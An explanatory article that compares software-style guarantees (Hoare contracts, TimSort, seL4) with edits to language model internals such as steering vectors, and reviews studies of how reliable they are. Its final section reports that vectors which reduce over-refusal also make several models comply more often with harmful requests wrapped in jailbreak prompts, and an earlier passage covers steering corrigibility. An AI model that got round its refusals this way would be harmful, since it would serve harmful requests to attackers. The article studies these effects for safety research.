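# Can Edits to a Model's Internal Representations Carry Software-Style Guarantees?

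## What a software guarantee promises and what an internal edit changes

An internal edit is a deliberate change to the numbers inside a trained neural network, made to alter one of its behaviors. A developer might want a language model to refuse fewer harmless requests, or to update its answer about a fact that has changed. Retraining the model is slow and can change other behaviors, so researchers instead add a vector to the network's intermediate results while it runs, or overwrite some of its stored parameters. These methods take little compute and often work, but it is less clear how far anyone can rely on them. Ordinary software is a natural comparison because programmers have had more than half a century to work out what it means to promise that a piece of code does its job.

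### A sorting function and its contract

Here is a small Python function that sorts a list of numbers in ascending order. It takes each number in turn and slides it left past every larger one.

```
def sort(a):
    for i in range(1, len(a)):
        x = a[i]
        j = i
        while j > 0 and a[j-1] > x:
            a[j] = a[j-1]
            j = j - 1
        a[j] = x
```

A precondition states what must be true before the function runs. Here, `a` must be a list of numbers, any two of which the machine can compare. The comparison requirement matters because Python has a special value, "not a number", for which every such comparison is false. Given 3, "not a number", 1, the function leaves the list unchanged.

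The postcondition requires the list to be in ascending order afterwards and to hold the same numbers as before. The second requirement is needed because a function that overwrote every entry with zero would satisfy the first. Together, the precondition and postcondition form a specification, a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. The standard notation is adapted from Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), which uses P {Q} R to mean that if P holds before program Q starts, R holds when Q finishes. Showing that Q does finish requires a separate argument.

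Proving the postcondition requires an invariant, a condition that holds at every step. For this function, the invariant is that the first `i` numbers are in order among themselves at the start of each pass. For a list of any length, the invariant holds at first because a single number is trivially in order, each pass extends the ordered part by one number, and the whole list is in order after the last pass.

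A unit test covers much less. Suppose the programmer had mistyped `j > 0` as `j > 1`. The function would never move the first number, but it would still turn 1, 3, 2 into 1, 2, 3 and pass a test on that list, or on any other list that begins with its smallest number. Once somebody notices that it fails on 3, 1, 2, they can fix the bug and keep that list as a regression test, which they rerun after every change to check that this one failure has not come back. Testing every possible input is hopeless even for this function, because twenty different numbers have about 2.4 billion billion orderings.

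Fixing a failure without restoring the invariant behind it has caused trouble in widely used code. TimSort is the default sorting method in Python and Android, and in Java for objects. De Gouw and de Boer put the number of devices that use it well into the billions. TimSort splits a list into runs that are already in order, keeps their lengths on a stack, and merges the runs. Its stated invariant is that every run is longer than the run just above it on the stack, and also longer than the two runs above it put together. The lengths therefore grow quickly toward the bottom of the stack, so a short stack is enough, and Java's implementation reserves 40 slots for the largest arrays.

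De Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying OpenJDK’s Sort Method for Generic Collections*, tried to prove the Java version correct and found that the invariant was false. With lengths 120, 80, 25, 20, 30 on the stack, the code merges 25 and 20 into 45. It then checks only the top three entries, which satisfy the invariant, and stops, although 120 is now less than 80 plus 45. They built an array of 67,108,864 elements that needed 41 slots, and the program crashed. Java's maintainers had already responded to a related crash by raising a smaller limit from 19 slots to 24. An array of 65,536 elements can need 21 slots, so a regression test at that size would have passed after the change even though the invariant was still broken.

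De Gouw and colleagues proposed a repair that checks four entries instead of three. Their machine-checked proof of the repaired code runs to nearly three million steps. It establishes that the function always finishes without an error, but not that the output is sorted. The postcondition in the top-level contract is "true", which a function that did nothing would also satisfy. The proof was hard and caught a real bug, but users learn very little from the label "formally verified" until they read the postcondition. Code can also be correct when its comments state a false invariant. The KeY project's *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct* reports a full correctness proof for Java's other sorting routine, whose comments include a loop invariant that does not hold.

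In these contracts, de Gouw and colleagues also list the memory locations that each method may modify, under the keyword "assignable". The method must leave every other location unchanged.

### What a proof leaves to trust

Proofs about software also hold only under certain conditions. Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* contains a binary search, a routine for finding an item in a sorted list, which he proved correct and tested. In *Extra, Extra*, Bloch (2006) explained why it fails anyway. The routine finds a midpoint by adding two positions and halving the sum. On a list of about a billion elements, the sum can exceed the largest integer the machine can hold and wrap round to a negative number. The same line was in Java's library for about nine years before it broke somebody's program. Hoare had already described three ways a machine might handle such an overflow, and had pointed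 out that a proved property holds only on machines that obey the axioms the prover chose.

The best-known attempt to do this thoroughly is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts the original effort at 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,500 lines of C code. The central theorem is that the code behaves only as its specification states. Further theorems show that one program cannot alter or read another's data without authorization. For some processors, another proof shows that the compiled machine code matches the C code. Proofcraft (2026), a company that continues to extend the proofs, finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors in August.

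seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what remains to be trusted. On Arm there are about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code, and another 1,200 lines that run at start-up. The processor has to work as its makers describe, the code that manages its caches (small, fast stores of recently used data) has to be right, and no attached device may overwrite the kernel's memory. The confidentiality theorem does not cover secrets that leak through timing.

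The seL4 project has counted no functional-correctness defects in some 10,000 lines of verified code since 2009, but it has found defects in every class of code that the proofs leave out, as their list of assumptions would suggest. seL4 (2026) disclosed a critical one in the notes to its July 2026 release. A program with the right permissions could crash the whole system by requesting cache maintenance on memory that was no longer in use. Verified 32-bit Arm configurations could crash too, but this did not make the theorem false, because the proof assumed correct cache maintenance.

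A proof also cannot show that the specification is a good one. Heiser notes that people's expectations of a kernel are informal, so no theorem can capture all of them. The project runs hundreds of tests on every code change, and some of them check whether the specification describes what the developers wanted.

Proving properties of software now takes much less labor. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write about 6.5 million lines of proof about the code of the Signal messaging protocol. Those proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description that a reader has to trust. The reader also has to trust the program that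 checks the proofs. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) links to two postmortems from August on soundness bugs in the checker of Lean, the proof system used in the Signal work, and describes additional checkers meant to catch such errors. As proving gets easier, more of the work is in stating the property to be proved, which is the harder task when the property is about a language model.

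### Inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama 2 7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, each vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in this model. At each token position, each layer computes an update from the vectors at that position and earlier ones, then adds it to the vector at that position. This running sum is called the residual stream, and all the vectors the network computes along the way are called activations. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine how likely each token is to come next. The weights, about seven billion numbers in this model, define all of these computations. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while the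 model runs.

A single one of the 4,096 entries usually has no clear meaning. Many researchers think concepts correspond to directions instead, so that the further an activation lies along a certain direction, the more strongly the concept is present. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found such directions for truthfulness, refusal and sentiment. One reason to expect them is that a layer takes in the residual stream largely through weighted sums of its entries, and a weighted sum measures how far a vector lies along one direction. The link between concepts and directions is still a hypothesis, and Braun and colleagues conclude that some behaviors have no coherent direction.

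Researchers commonly look for these directions with probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. The simplest kind computes w·h + b, where h is the activation, w is a direction learned from labeled examples and b is a constant, and classifies the property as present when the result is positive. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that later layers use it.

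A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum over a large dictionary of directions,

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

with nearly all of the coefficients f at zero for any given token. Each direction d is a feature, and a person or another model guesses what it stands for by reading the texts that activate it. The dictionary often has many more than 4,096 directions, so they cannot all be perpendicular to one another. A push along one feature therefore also moves the activation a little along others. The sum is only approximately equal to h, too, and the labels are guesses, so an edit that works through these features inherits both kinds of error.

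### Two ways to make an edit

The basic run-time edit is one addition:

h′ = h + λs

Here h is the original activation, s is the steering vector, and λ sets the strength of the edit. To find s, Braun and colleagues use pairs of texts that differ only in the answer. For honesty, both texts might contain the question "Is the sky often blue?", followed by "Yes" in the first and "No" in the second. They record the activation at the answer in both texts, subtract the second from the first, and average the differences over the training pairs. They then add s at layer 13 while the model answers new questions.

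A weight edit changes the stored numbers instead. If a layer multiplies an incoming vector x by a matrix W, and the editor replaces W with W + Δ, the output changes by Δx. This change depends on x and is zero for any x that Δ maps to zero, whereas the steering vector adds the same amount to every activation. An operator can switch off a run-time edit or vary its strength between conversations, but whoever serves the model has to remember to apply it. A weight edit is saved in the model file, so it needs no separate step. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) lists parameter editing and activation-level intervention as separate routes to control, but the two overlap, since a constant vector added at every position could also be stored as an extra parameter.

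The steering formula guarantees how much the edit changes h·s, which measures how far the activation lies along s. After the edit, this quantity equals h·s + λ‖s‖², where ‖s‖ is the length of s. It therefore rises by exactly λ‖s‖² at that layer for every possible prompt, apart from rounding error, and no test is needed to confirm this. But the guarantee covers only an internal quantity. More than half of the layers come after the edit and transform the shifted vector nonlinearly, and Braun and colleagues found prompts on which the edit made the intended answer less likely. Proving something about the answer requires extending the guarantee through all of those layers.

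### A contract for an edit

Suppose an edit is meant to make a chat model refuse to explain how to build explosives. Call the original model M and the edited one M′. A contract in the style of the sorting function would begin:

- For every prompt x in the set X, the answer M′(x) is one of the acceptable answers A(x).
- For every prompt x in the set K, the answers M′(x) and M(x) differ by no more than ε.

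X is the set of requests that the edit should catch, and A(x) is the set of refusals. For the sorting function, a few lines of code can check whether an input is legal and whether an output is right. Nobody can write such a program for "asks how to build explosives", and people disagree about whether chemistry homework or scenes in novels count. In practice, a researcher replaces X with a list of prompts and A(x) with a second model's classifications, so any guarantee covers only that list and those classifications.

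K contains everything the edit should leave unchanged, and ε is the tolerance. Researchers call success on this clause specificity. The clause serves the same purpose as "assignable" in the Java contracts, but a Java program keeps its data in separate locations, while in a network thousands of concepts share the same 4,096 numbers. A steering vector shifts every activation it is added to, including those for a recipe or a tax question. Setting ε to zero would rule out nearly every such edit, so someone has to choose a tolerance and a way to measure the difference, and whether a model passes can depend on the measure.

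The contract also has to cover a second edit. Hoare's rule for running two programs in sequence requires the first to end in the condition from which the second is proved to work. Edits seldom satisfy this rule. If a researcher tested edit B on the original model but applies edit A first, B acts on activations that the tests never included. Even the internal guarantee changes when two vectors s and t are added at the same layer, with strengths λ and μ. The activation's dot product with s then changes by λ‖s‖² + μ(s·t), so the second edit strengthens or weakens the first unless the two directions are perpendicular.

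### How strong is the claim?

Saying that an edit "works" can mean at least three things. The strongest claim is that it works for every input in a given set, which a single counterexample would refute. Establishing this requires a proof and an exact definition of the set, such as all vectors within a certain distance of a given one. Such proofs exist for some networks and some edits.

A weaker claim is that the failure rate on a given distribution of inputs is below some limit. If an evaluator draws 300 prompts at random from a model's traffic and sees no failures, they can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 1 percent. At a million requests a day, that still allows thousands of daily failures. The bound no longer applies if the traffic changes. It also doesn't cover jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer what it was trained to refuse,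 because attackers don't choose their prompts at random from the traffic.

Most published results on edits apply only to the inputs tested. Programmers often rely on similar evidence, and for a short program such as a sorting function this is often reasonable, because someone reading the code can see which other inputs will take the same path as a tested one. Reading a language model's weights doesn't show this, so passing a few tests is weaker evidence about an edited model than about a sorting function.

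To classify any of these guarantees, it is enough to know what property it promises, which inputs it covers, what assumptions it makes, and what people found when they tested those assumptions. If the property promised for the steering formula is an increase in h·s, then h·s rises by a known amount on all inputs, assuming only that the computer does the addition correctly. If the promised property is that the model answers more honestly, the inputs shrink to the questions that people have tested. The assumptions now include that honesty has one direction at layer 13 and that the later layers respond to it in the same way on untested questions.

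## Steering vectors from contrasting examples: do passed tests carry over?

The honesty vector described earlier comes from a method called contrastive activation addition. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, and many later studies adopted it because it is simple and takes little compute. The evidence for it consists of test results, so how far we can rely on it depends on whether those results hold for untested prompts.

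### A vector from three questions

Suppose activations had two entries instead of 4,096, and a researcher had three questions about honesty. With the honest answer appended to each question, the activations at the answer are (3, 1), (2, 3) and (4, 2). With the dishonest answer, they are (1, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2). Subtracting the dishonest activation from the honest one for each question gives (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0). The steering vector is the average of these differences, s = (2, 0).

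Subtracting removes whatever the two activations share, such as the topic of the question, and averaging removes most of what varies from one pair to the next. Here the second entry goes up in one pair and down in another, so it cancels out in the average.

To steer with strength λ = 1, the researcher adds s to each new activation. An activation of (1, 5) becomes (3, 5), and its dot product with s rises from 2 to 6, which is the guaranteed increase of λ‖s‖² = 4. The effect on the model's answer depends on the later layers. For a small push, the model's score for the honest answer minus its score for the dishonest one changes by roughly a weighted sum of the changes in the two entries, with weights that depend on the prompt. If the weights on some prompt are 1 and 2, the vector increases this difference by 1×2 + 2×0 = 2. If they are −0.5 and 1 on another prompt, it decreases the difference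 by 1, and the model becomes less likely to answer honestly. The way s is calculated does not rule out prompts of the second kind.

In the real method, Panickssery and colleagues label the two answers A and B, record activations at the letter, and add the vector at every token position after the user's prompt. They tested seven behaviors on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2, with 50 held-out questions for each behavior. One behavior was corrigibility, a willingness to let people change or correct the model. In the larger model, adding the vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. A system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) telling the model to be corrigible raised the probability to 0.79 alone and to 0.93 with the vector added.

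The effect of steering also carried over from multiple-choice questions to answers in the model's own words, which GPT-4 rated. For sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, the effect of further training on the same questions did not carry over. Steering barely changed scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Computing a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor.

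These are good results for such a crude operation, but the same data include exceptions. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the sycophancy vector lowered the probability of sycophantic answers from 0.63 to 0.60. Larger multipliers made the text worse, so Panickssery and colleagues kept to a limited range. Each figure is also an average over 50 questions, so it can rise even if the vector lowers the probability on many of them.

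### Reversals behind the averages

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined how steering affected individual questions. They built vectors for 40 datasets, mostly about a model's personality and views, in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they measured the gap between the scores of the two answers at seven steering strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the gap as strength increased. The vector works on a question if the slope is positive and backfires if it is negative. Vectors backfired on some questions for every behavior, and on almost half the questions in several datasets.

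Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues had randomized which letter stood for the target behavior, which should have canceled any difference between "A" and "B" out of the vector. The vectors still steered better toward one letter than the other. The favored letter varied by dataset, and for corrigibility, one of the more steerable behaviors, it was "B". A similar bias appeared between "Yes" and "No". These biases explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

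Tan and colleagues also changed the instructions around the questions, for example by adding a user message that discouraged the behavior. Behaviors that steered well under the original prompt mostly steered well under the new one. The rank correlation between the two settings was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, where 1 would mean that the behaviors kept exactly the same order. Passed tests therefore carry over to some extent, but on average the vectors worked less well under the changed instructions, particularly in Qwen. A rank correlation can miss this drop because it can stay high even when every effect shrinks. The vectors also transferred less well when the unsteered model behaved differently in the two settings. This is a problem because people usually want to steer a model toward behavior it does not already show.

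Braun and colleagues then measured how common reversals were across 36 datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat. They built each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. The vectors moved about a third of all answers in the wrong direction, ranging from 3 percent in the best dataset to 50 percent in the worst. The choice of behavior mattered much more than the wording of the training prompts. They tried seven ways of writing the prompts, some with explicit instructions or worked examples, and none was clearly better than the others.

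### Could a developer check a precondition first?

It would help to know which behaviors steer reliably before using a vector. Braun and colleagues found a clue in the directions of the differences that go into the average. In the example above, the differences were (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0), which all point roughly the same way. If they had been (2, 2), (2, −2) and (−1, 0), the method would still produce a vector, the average (1, 0), but the third question's difference would point in the opposite direction.

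*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a longer follow-up, measures this as directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Directional agreement is 0.93 for the first set of differences above and 0.14 for the second. Across the 36 datasets, steering tended to have larger effects and fewer reversals where agreement was higher, and where the two groups of activations were more clearly separated along the steering direction.

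More training data does not solve the problem. Braun found that for most datasets, a vector built from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500. The average stabilizes quickly, but when the differences point in different directions, its direction represents few of them.

The pattern also holds in newer models. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on 38 datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

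SNR = ‖s‖² / (V⁺ + V⁻),

where V⁺ and V⁻ are the total variances of the activations for the two kinds of answer. The ratio is high when the two groups are far apart compared with the scatter inside each. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76, and it stayed at 0.74 after they controlled for differences between datasets or between layers. Directional agreement did nearly as well.

To find out why, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations in which they knew the concept's true direction. The ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the computed vector matched that direction. This fits the explanation that steering fails when the examples do not recover the right direction, although the artificial data were built on the assumption that a single right direction exists.

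A developer can compute such a measure from the training examples before steering anything, which makes it convenient as a precondition. Meeting a precondition in a software contract guarantees the result, whereas a correlation of 0.76 leaves about 42 percent of the variation in steerability unexplained and provides no cutoff above which reversals stop. Even the most reliable dataset in Braun and colleagues' study had a 3 percent reversal rate. The measure is therefore more useful for rejecting a bad vector than for certifying a good one. Bhattarai and Alhanai also tested only multiple-choice answers, and they point out that better separation could improve steerability while making the model's prose less fluent.

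Checking each answer would be closer to what a programmer wants. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered answers from three small models, using 150 concepts, 50 prompts and a wide range of strengths. A judge model labeled each answer as under-steered, successful, or steered so hard that it no longer addressed the prompt coherently. Only 11 to 23 percent succeeded, depending on the model and method, partly because the total includes strengths that were far too low or too high. Surface features such as emojis and capital letters were the hardest to produce, succeeding 7 to 15 percent of the time. A few lines of code could check for capital letters exactly, so steering did worst on some of the properties that are easiest to specify.

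Fan and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict the outcome from activations during the first six tokens of the answer. On concepts absent from its training data, it scored around 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It caught about nine in ten over-steered answers but mistook 20 to 37 percent of the successful ones for under-steered. The classifier resembles an assertion in a program, a check that stops execution when something is wrong, but it is a statistical model and can let a bad answer through. Fan and colleagues also used it to pick the 20 most promising steering strengths for each prompt. Trying only those, they found a working strength about 98 percent as often as an exhaustive search did, while generating about 11 percent as many tokens.

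### What else changes, and in which languages

These predictors concern the first clause of the contract, the intended change. The second clause, that everything else stays within a tolerance, needs its own tests. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) included two simple ones in *AxBench*, which compares steering with other ways of controlling a model. They tried to insert 500 concepts into the answers of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A judge model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

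Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average at steering, and fine-tuning methods scored between 0.615 and 0.741. A vector from the difference of means, the same calculation as in contrastive activation addition, scored 0.239, and sparse autoencoder features scored 0.165. Yet the difference-of-means vectors were among the best tools for detecting whether a text contained the concept. Linear probes were nearly as good at detection but scored only 0.098 at steering. A direction can therefore pass a demanding test of detection and still work poorly for steering.

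Some of the poor results reflected how people used the tools. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used supervised examples to help select and label sparse autoencoder features, and came close to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, on the same benchmark. Wu and colleagues' fine-tuning score of 0.615 came from LoRA, so prompting would still be ahead.

In October, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) released SteerScope, the most thorough comparison so far, in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* This set of tests covers 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma models. Of its 15 metrics, one measures the intended effect and eleven measure side effects, including changes in fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. The other three measure how well an effect transfers to other languages and how much it depends on the training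 examples. Yang and colleagues ran the tests that need less compute on all 500 concepts and the others on 50.

For methods with adjustable strength, the intended effect was plotted against the average of the eleven side effects. On both models, no activation method achieved a stronger effect than prompting without also causing more side effects. A-PSR, the best of the newer methods, uses a learned vector at every layer and adjusts its strength from token to token. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, out of a possible 2, but worsened the eleven other measures by an average of 11 and 12 percent of their range, respectively.

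Because this score is an average, a method that completely destroyed one of the eleven abilities and left the other ten untouched would score only 9 percent. Yang and colleagues also report each measure separately, and the ranking of the methods changes from one measure to another. The separate figures are the relevant ones for a contract, because unchanged fluency doesn't help a developer who needs correct arithmetic.

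Steering does have advantages in these results. A-PSR beats prompting on the AxBench score, so Wu and colleagues' ranking no longer holds for the newest methods. An operator can also increase the steering strength to get a stronger effect than prompting gives, if they accept the drawbacks. At low strengths, some vectors improved abilities they were not meant to affect. Reversing those vectors removed or reversed the gains, which suggests that the gains came from concepts overlapping inside the model rather than from a chance effect of added noise.

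Yang and colleagues then took methods tuned on English prompts and tried them in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table gives some of their results for the smaller Gemma model, as changes from the unsteered model in the same language. All three measures run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Fluency lost, English | Fluency lost, other languages |
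|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

With the difference-of-means vector, the concept appeared as often in the other languages as in English, but relevance and fluency fell more than twice as much. A regression test that checked only for the concept would have passed. This pattern was typical. Of the 13 methods with a large enough effect to compare, 11 lost more relevance outside English than in it, and 9 lost more fluency. FLAS, which uses a separate network to generate the edit from a description of the concept, was an exception because it lost more than half of its intended effect.

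These studies tested models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they don't show how steering behaves in the much larger models that companies now deploy.

### Different vectors, same test results

Passing all of these tests does not establish that a vector points along the model's internal direction for honesty. Braun and colleagues had already seen a sign of this problem. Vectors built for the same behavior from differently worded prompts performed about equally well, even though their cosine similarities were as low as 0.07, which means that they were almost perpendicular.

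In the two-entry example, on the prompt with weights 1 and 2, the vector (2, 0) widens the gap between the answers by 1×2 + 2×0 = 2. The vector (4, −1) also widens it by 2, since 1×4 + 2×(−1) = 2. The two vectors differ by (2, −1), whose weighted sum is zero, so adding any multiple of that difference to the steering vector does not change the answer to this prompt.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turn this into a general argument. Let J be the matrix that holds the weights for every token score the model produces. For a vector v added at strength α, the scores are approximately

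o ≈ o₀ + αJv,

where o₀ is the vector of unsteered scores. If a vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. The set of all such v₀ is called the null space of J. If it contains anything besides zero, infinitely many different vectors produce the same output, and no test of the output can single out one of them.

The proof explicitly assumes that the later layers are smooth enough for the linear approximation, that the prompts are varied enough for different levels of a trait to produce distinguishable activations, and that steering at the chosen layer can affect the output at all. It also applies only to steering at a single layer with no further restrictions on the vector. The approximation gets worse as the steering strength increases.

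Two further conditions matter more. First, J must have a null space, which the dimensions alone don't guarantee because the vocabulary is much larger than the activation vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that about 94 percent of the dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B are inert, but they base this on how much activations vary across 200 prompts, not on J itself, and they acknowledge that they have not shown the two to be the same. With one activation per prompt, 200 prompts could reveal at most 199 active dimensions out of 4,096, so the sample size accounts for much of that figure.

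Second, J changes from prompt to prompt, and the proof needs a v₀ that lies in the null space of J for every prompt. The vectors (2, 0) and (4, −1) have the same effect on one example prompt, but on the one with weights −0.5 and 1, (2, 0) narrows the gap by 1 and (4, −1) narrows it by 3.

Venkatesh and Kurapath built steering vectors for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They added random perpendicular directions to each vector and had classifiers rate the text the models produced. The ratings changed on average by about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Effects below 0.2 are usually considered negligible. Text produced with vectors from two extraction methods also received similar ratings, although the vectors' cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32.

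However, the outputs were not identical. When the added direction was as long as the steering vector, it changed Qwen's token scores about as much as steering itself had, but the classifiers did not detect most of that change. In another test, the differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 standard deviations even on familiar prompts, which Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute to noisy classifiers. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the theorem's, which is that many different vectors give similar results on the tests researchers commonly use.

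This does no harm if the contract covers only outputs on a fixed list of prompts, just as two sorting functions can work in completely different ways and both be correct. It matters once someone relies on the vector beyond that list, because two vectors that perform equally on every tested prompt can perform differently on an untested one. A second edit can also affect them differently. Adding (0, 1) to the activations leaves their dot product with (2, 0) unchanged but lowers their dot product with (4, −1), so a later edit could interfere with only one of two vectors that passed the same tests.

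Extra structure could in principle restore a unique answer. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, a version of the same work on the ICLR conference site, lists four candidates: statistical independence between the underlying traits, sparsity, agreement across several environments, and consistency across layers. Each would rule out some of the tied vectors. For instance, sparsity would favor (2, 0) over (4, −1) because (2, 0) has fewer nonzero entries, but this helps only if the model represents the trait sparsely. Venkatesh and Kurapath did not test whether such constraints recover a unique vector in a real model. When they tried prompts with new topics and genres, most of the ties remained.

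## Steering a model to refuse less: a side effect the usual tests miss

Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. Researchers call this over-refusal. A developer could try to correct it with a vector that makes the model more willing to answer, but the same vector might also make the model answer requests it should refuse. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested for this and found a loss of safety that the usual checks on steering would have missed.

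### Three levels of specificity

The second clause of the contract for an edit requires specificity, which Goyal and Daumé divide into three levels. General specificity means that the model keeps its unrelated abilities, such as fluent prose and arithmetic. Control specificity means that the model keeps behavior close to the target, so a model steered to answer harmless requests should still refuse harmful ones. Robust specificity means that the model keeps this related behavior even when the prompts change, including under a jailbreak.

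Goyal and Daumé reviewed twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Eight included some test of general specificity, two tested control specificity, and none tested robust specificity, although SteerScope has since measured jailbreaks.

### Five methods on four models

The experiment compared five ways of finding a direction, using 256 training examples. Two, difference of means and the weights of a linear probe, contrast activations for helpful answers with activations for refusals. In the third, an optimizer adjusts a supervised steering vector to make the model more likely to produce the helpful answers. ReFT-r1 combines the probe's training objective with the supervised one. Partial orthogonalization computes a false-refusal direction f from harmless requests that look dangerous and a true-refusal direction t from harmful ones. It subtracts from f part of its component along t, then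 removes the resulting direction from the model's activations.

Partial orthogonalization protects genuine refusals by design. To give the other four methods similar protection, Goyal and Daumé added harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, to the examples of desired behavior. They chose each steering strength to maximize the gap between compliance with harmless and harmful requests on 100 validation examples.

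They then tested each method on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. To measure robust specificity, they combined each of 100 harmful requests with each of 25 known jailbreak prompts, which gave 2,500 test cases. Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, scored the answers. A safety score of 1 means it found no harm. Each cell in the table gives the unsteered model's score, followed by the range of changes across the five methods.

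| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 (+0.04 to +0.10) | 0.97 (−0.10 to +0.01) | 0.55 (−0.30 to −0.19) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.84 (+0.04 to +0.10) | 0.88 (−0.03 to +0.05) | 0.60 (−0.18 to −0.05) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 (+0.16 to +0.32) | 0.95 (−0.08 to +0.01) | 0.92 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.63 (+0.09 to +0.18) | 0.92 (+0.04) | 0.60 (−0.16 to −0.10) |

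Every method made every model more willing to answer harmless requests and less safe under jailbreaks. On these measures, every method reduced the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's safety at least twice as much as it increased its helpfulness.

A regression suite that covered only general and control specificity would pass 15 of the 20 combinations of model and method, because those 15 show no statistically significant drop on any of its tests. But all 15 were less safe under jailbreaks, by 0.09 to 0.28. The test on plain harmful requests was also fairly easy to pass, because Goyal and Daumé chose the steering strengths partly to keep compliance with such requests low.

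The protective examples helped less than one might expect. Without them, the four methods that add a vector lowered the larger Llama model's jailbreak safety by 0.27 to 0.32. With them, the supervised vector improved most clearly, lowering safety by 0.19 instead of 0.32. But some of that improvement came from bringing over-refusal back. On a second, harder set of harmless requests, the vector lowered compliance by 0.21 with the protective examples, whereas it had raised compliance by 0.32 without them.

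The same pattern appears outside refusal. Goyal and Daumé also steered models to answer from a supplied text rather than from memory when the two conflicted. The steered models did so more often, and they still answered about as well when given no text. But when the supplied text was related to the question but irrelevant, such as one on the 1996 basketball champions for a question about 1994, the larger Llama model's accuracy fell by 0.21 to 0.25 from a baseline of 0.46.

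### Why the plain requests passed

A simplified example shows how a vector can pass one safety test and fail the other. Suppose a model refuses any request whose activation scores above 5 along some direction. A plain request for bomb-making instructions scores 10, and the question about the prop knife scores 6. A jailbreak lowers the bomb request's score to 7, but the model still refuses it. A developer then adds a vector that lowers every score by 2.5. The prop-knife question drops to 3.5, so the model answers it, as intended. The plain bomb request drops to 7.5 and is still refused, but the jailbroken version drops to 4.5 and the model complies.

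When Goyal and Daumé plotted activations in two dimensions, harmful requests with a jailbreak attached lay much closer to the harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. This pattern fits this account, but it is only suggestive evidence about the cause, because a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of what the model computes.

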